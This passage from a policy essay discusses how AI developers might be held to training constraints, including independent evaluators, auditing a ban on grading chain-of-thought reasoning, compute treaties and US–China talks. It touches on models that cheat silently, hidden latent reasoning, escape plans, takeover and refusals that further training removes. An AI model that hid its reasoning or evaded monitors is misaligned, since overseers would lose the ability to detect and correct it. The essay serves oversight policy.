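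By December 2026, METR's staff had been inside Anthropic since mid-October, while OpenAI had signed contracts but made less progress. In mid-November, The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported that Apollo's four-month project had no known start date yet, so it could hardly finish before mid-March. thezvi welcomed the four choices but noted that none of the assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is what a rival would most want to know.

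Both companies also choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to act as another embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and a competitor has good reason to agree.

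### Checking one rule

Suppose two developers agree not to show their graders the chain of thought, and each lets an evaluator check that it complies. The table lists what the evaluator would need and how a breach could still go undetected.

| What the evaluator needs to see | What it would establish | How a breach could be missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Code that prepares each grader's input** | What the graders should receive | The evaluator overlooks one grader, or reads a different version from the one that ran. |
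| **Stored grader inputs from random episodes** | What the graders did receive | The sample contains no affected episode, or the log leaves out part of the input. |
| **Checkpoints, scores and chips to repeat some updates** | Whether the recorded scores produced the model | The evaluator mistakes a small discrepancy for rounding. |
| **Penalties for length, language or style** | Whether the reasoning affected the score in some other way | Engineers think of the penalty as a technical setting and do not mention it. |
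| **The history of the training tasks and of any model whose outputs went into them** | Whether pressure entered indirectly | Staff used a monitor to remove the tasks on which it caught cheating, leaving those where the model cheated silently. |
| **Engineers, in private** | Known exceptions and recent faults | Nobody has noticed the fault, or nobody dares to report it. |

The stored inputs are most useful for catching accidents. For example, a program might delete everything before the marker that ends the reasoning and send the rest to the grader. The code looks correct, but if the model omits the marker, the program deletes nothing and the grader receives the whole chain of thought. An evaluator could easily miss this by reading only the code, but would see it at once in an affected input.

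The number of inputs to check depends on how common the fault is. The largest lapse at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought. An evaluator who drew 50 episodes at random from the affected training would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one exposed episode. For a fault affecting one episode in a thousand, 50 episodes would give only a 5% chance, and the evaluator would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The sample also has to cover all of training. An evaluator who received only early checkpoints would probably have missed the smaller fault in Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly affected late episodes. METR's first assessment at OpenAI would also not reveal a breach in any run other than the largest.

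Anthropic's staff had access to everything in the table and were still slow to notice the larger fault. A developer determined to cheat could hide forbidden training better, by keeping false logs or by moving the training to a run it never declared. A routine check of stored inputs would take little effort, however, and would be quite effective at catching accidents. After 3,000 clean samples, an evaluator could tell a rival with 95% confidence that the fault affected no more than about 0.1% of episodes. The rival would still have to trust that the logs were genuine and that the evaluator, whom the other company had chosen, was free to report a breach.

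## How many developers must comply

Evaluators can check only the developers that give them access, and no agreement is likely to include everyone. How much the developers outside the agreement matter depends on the kind of harm.

### Accidents, misuse and takeover

Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident, such as a more damaging version of the attack on Hugging Face, and a training constraint cuts that chance to 0.2%. If no developer adopts the constraint, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 18%. It falls to 10.5% if five developers adopt it, 4% if nine do, and 2% if all ten do. Each developer that joins lowers the chance of an accident by 1.5 to 2 percentage points, so the agreement still reduces the risk if one developer refuses.

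Preventing deliberate misuse requires wider compliance, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try every model on the market. If nine developers train their models to refuse and the tenth does not, that person is delayed by only a few hours. The constraint therefore has to cover every developer whose models are good enough to help, and that group keeps growing. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a rule for the leading companies alone would delay general access to a new dangerous ability by roughly that long.

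In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say they think humanity would probably survive even very large catastrophes caused by misuse. They worry more about AI systems that become capable enough to take power from people permanently. Only a few companies could build such a system at first, so a rule could start with them, but others would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

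Limits on rewards and rules that keep a model's reasoning readable mainly reduce the chance that a developer loses control of its own model. A company gains from being able to read its model's plan to escape, even if its rivals can't read theirs. Partial adoption is therefore useful as long as the companies that adopt these constraints stay near the frontier.

### How a weak rule can backfire

A rule that covers only some developers also changes how the others behave. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model of an AI race can be used to calculate this effect. With a lead Δ of 0.2 and an enmity e of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

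Now add a legal minimum, m. If it binds both teams, the follower cannot go below m to overtake, so the leader can choose any level up to m + Δ without losing. Its safety level becomes

$$q = \min\left(1, \; \max\left(\frac{\Delta}{e}, \; m + \Delta\right)\right)$$

Even a minimum of 0.1, which is lower than the level the leader already chose, raises the leader's level to 0.3. If the minimum binds only the leader, it has no effect up to 0.2. Above that, the follower overtakes with a safety level just below m − 0.2, assuming the leader does no more than the law requires. The chance of disaster is then:

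| Legal minimum | Binds both teams | Binds only the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 80% | 80% |
| **0.1** | 70% | 80% |
| **0.3** | 50% | 90% |
| **0.4** | 40% | 80% |
| **0.6** | 20% | 60% |

A minimum of 0.3 that covers only the leader is worse than no rule, because the leader then loses the race and the follower has little room to be safe. A stricter minimum, m, does better than no rule once it exceeds Δ + Δ/e, which is 0.4 here.

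As with a voluntary commitment by the leader, the good results in the last column depend on the follower using the extra room for safety. The results in the first column are less fragile because they require only a minimum that no developer can avoid.

### A coalition that controls the chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and check each other's compliance.

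The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban is so strict that it would have forbidden DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. The leading developers overtook that model long ago.

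Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones, and allow large clusters only in facilities that inspectors monitor. The limit outside those facilities would be the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, 16 of them would need four years to reach the banned level. But they would pass 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about two weeks, so someone could carry out a run that requires approval without using a monitored facility.

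The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that such a treaty could work even if some countries did not join. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips. TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips need. A coalition that included these countries and China could deny chips to everyone else. It could also stop outsiders from renting its computers, because it would check what each cluster was doing. Chips that other countries already own would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

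Members would gain access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services. If a country still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware. Before withdrawing, a member would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its own clusters.

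Partial adoption therefore relies on force as a last resort. The team cites the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent, but also mentions North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. A coalition could hardly disable data centres in a nuclear-armed country without risking war, so China would have to join willingly.

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they accept that the political will does not exist. They also concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead. It would limit computing power but not training methods, so a developer below the threshold could still choose its own rewards and architecture. But these limits would remove much of the competitive reason for refusing a training constraint, because no rival could train a far more capable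 system in the meantime.

### Better algorithms and banned research

A limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. In a year, 16 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a sixteenth of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after about two and a half years the same number of chips could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within a year. If it falls sixfold a year, they could do so after about a year and a half.

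These figures probably overstate what a country with few chips could do alone. The estimates of progress come from an industry with plenty of chips for experiments, and small models have gained less from new methods than large ones. The MIRI team thinks a poorly equipped state would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. The treaty would also let its technical body lower the thresholds immediately, for 30 days at a time, unless the governing council objected.

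The treaty is also meant to slow down the research. If it held improvement to a factor of 1.2 a year, the same 16 chips would need about 15 years of progress instead of two and a half. Members would prohibit their citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world, so a laboratory could not escape the ban by moving abroad. Auditors would work inside some organisations and interview researchers. The coalition would protect whistleblowers and pay for former AI developers to move into safer work, which would also make it more expensive for other countries to hire them.

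Regulators can count chips much more easily than they can track ideas, and the line between safety research and capability research is often unclear. Gradient regularization and human feedback, for example, each improved both safety and capability. Scher and colleagues want the research ban to be as narrow as possible, but a ban on anything likely to make training more efficient would also block some of the work that could let developers adopt safety constraints with little loss of capability. This problem becomes more serious as the case grows stronger for a negative alignment tax, which means that safety constraints improve capability.

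### Models that anyone can train further

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no later rule can recall them, and a user can retrain the model without the original constraints. This takes very little computing power. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters for 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, which changed how it answered dangerous questions. At the speed assumed above, 15 minutes comes to about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, nearly 3,000 times below the level at which the treaty would require approval.

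Further training added safety in this case, but it can also remove it by accident, as it did when the original model learned to reason at length. Deliberately removing a refusal would presumably take no more effort.

A constraint on architecture should last longer, because a user who wants latent reasoning from a model that learned to reason in text has to teach it a new way of working, and early attempts at this gave unimpressive results. But a published model could be easier to convert to recurrent depth than to a full latent chain of thought, because recurrent depth needs no new language of thought. Researchers could measure this by trying to convert open-weight models and recording the computation required.

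For open-weight models, a rule has to take effect before publication. It could require the developer to show that the model would not be dangerous even if somebody trained it further. Such a rule would protect against misuse only if it covered every developer, in every country, that publishes sufficiently capable weights.

### What the existing rules require

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the president called the approach corporate "self-policing". Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the results.

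The first of these promises comes closest to the training process. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, in which each company agrees to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment". This requires monitoring but doesn't restrict training methods, so a company could keep the promise while grading its models' chains of thought or replacing text with latent reasoning.

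The companies also have considerable freedom in how they check themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common auditor or single testing method, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state agency's report of a White House statement, lists the deadlines that followed a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of that month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce a timetable for technical controls that stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly.

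Unlike the accord, the laws are binding, but they mostly use the same tools. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. (MIRI's treaty would ban training at a tenth of the Act's threshold.) The duty to reduce risks could lead a developer to adopt a training constraint, but the Act lets developers choose their methods.

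California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. China's 2023 rules on generative AI affect training more directly, since they require lawful training data and call on companies to retrain models that produce illegal content. But they mainly regulate content and exempt systems not offered to the Chinese public, so a developer could train a dangerous research model without breaking them.

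None of these rules limits the planning horizon, forbids grading the chain of thought or caps opaque serial depth. The rules would help outsiders notice some of the damage from dropping a constraint, but a developer is still free to drop it. The EU's rules have the widest reach, because the European market is large enough to give even Chinese and American companies a reason to comply.

### Why rivals may not be free to agree

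American companies could fill this gap by agreeing on constraints among themselves, but antitrust law may stop them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Other agreements, such as those between competitors purely to restrict output, are illegal "per se", and the court does not consider their benefits.

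An agreement to slow down could well count as a restriction on output, since the companies would be agreeing to supply less capable models, or to supply them later, than they would under competition. Holland & Knight thinks that even a compelling safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement once a court has classed it as per se illegal. A safety argument also failed in 1978, when the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

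The legal risk of an agreement between developers depends heavily on its form. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable. A court would view the two very differently. By the same reasoning, a rule against showing graders the chain of thought might pass as a technical standard, and a court would probably weigh its benefits. A shared waiting period or a cap on training computation looks much more like a restriction on output. The legal risk is therefore greatest for the costly constraints that companies are least likely to adopt alone.

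The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law, but it does not obviously cover an agreement to do less development. Holland & Knight advises companies to involve the government and suggests that Congress may need to create a safe harbour, a legal exemption for agreements that meet certain conditions. Amodei, whose second step depends on coordination between companies, asks in a footnote for government mediation or antitrust waivers. The president's signature on the accord does not amend the Sherman Act, so it is unclear how far the signatories could go towards limiting the pace of development in their meetings on standards.

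A law that imposed the constraint directly would avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a statute, not making an agreement. Companies can also act alone. Embedding evaluators requires no contact with competitors, and a company may generally follow a rival's example if it decides independently. Anthropic needed no agreement to delay after OpenAI's pauses. But a company that delays alone has no assurance that others will follow.

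A safe harbour would also revive the worry about capture. An exemption broad enough to cover a slowdown could also cover a cartel that protects the leading companies, so Congress would have to limit it to particular constraints and require the companies to publish the terms.

### What Chinese developers do

None of the accord's signatories is Chinese, and no leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have promised to preserve readable reasoning. Chinese developers have still used some of the same constraints, such as the KL penalty in Kimi's training. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

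That loss is a small monitorability tax, which DeepSeek accepted though no agreement required it to. DeepSeek also scored the reasoning itself, which breaks the strictest rule about graders. It did so to make the text pleasant for users to read. A model can write its reasoning in tidy Chinese or English without revealing everything it is doing.

A limit of 20,000 on opaque serial depth would not have held these developers back so far, but that could change quickly. Methods that save computing power help developers with few chips more than their rivals, and recurrent depth is reportedly such a method. Export controls intended to preserve the American lead might therefore encourage Chinese developers to adopt it.

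Open publication also has diplomatic value for the Chinese government. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing was using open-source AI to court other countries when the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September. If a rule made Chinese companies withhold their best weights, the companies would therefore lose customers and Beijing would lose some influence.

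### What the US–China dialogue has produced

At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A regular dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share good practice in testing models before release, and that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

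The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little in writing. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

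Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding concerns how armies use finished systems, so it would not restrict training even if both sides kept to it.

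By early December, the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents, but had announced no limit on how either country's developers train their models. The incident channel may still matter, because in the race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a belief in the danger ends the laggard's sprint.

The United States tightened its controls on chips, and TechRadar reports that the new restrictions cover Chinese organisations that rent advanced processors in overseas data centres. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own, but KJZZ quotes Trump's warning that if America stops selling chips, "they'll make them themselves". If Trump is right, the controls will gradually weaken the hold over the supply chain that MIRI's coalition depends on. A treaty would have more control over chips if China joined before building its own supply.

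American politicians may not accept even a large lead over China as a reason to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before slowing down, and getting no clear answer. She argues that the obstacle is mostly psychological, because evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people keep describing China as catching up or about to win. The measured lag varies with the test, and a benchmark could miss an important advantage. But a government that wants China to comply first, or wants a safe lead before it acts, could say in advance how long that lead must be. Otherwise, no measurement of Chinese progress can meet its condition.
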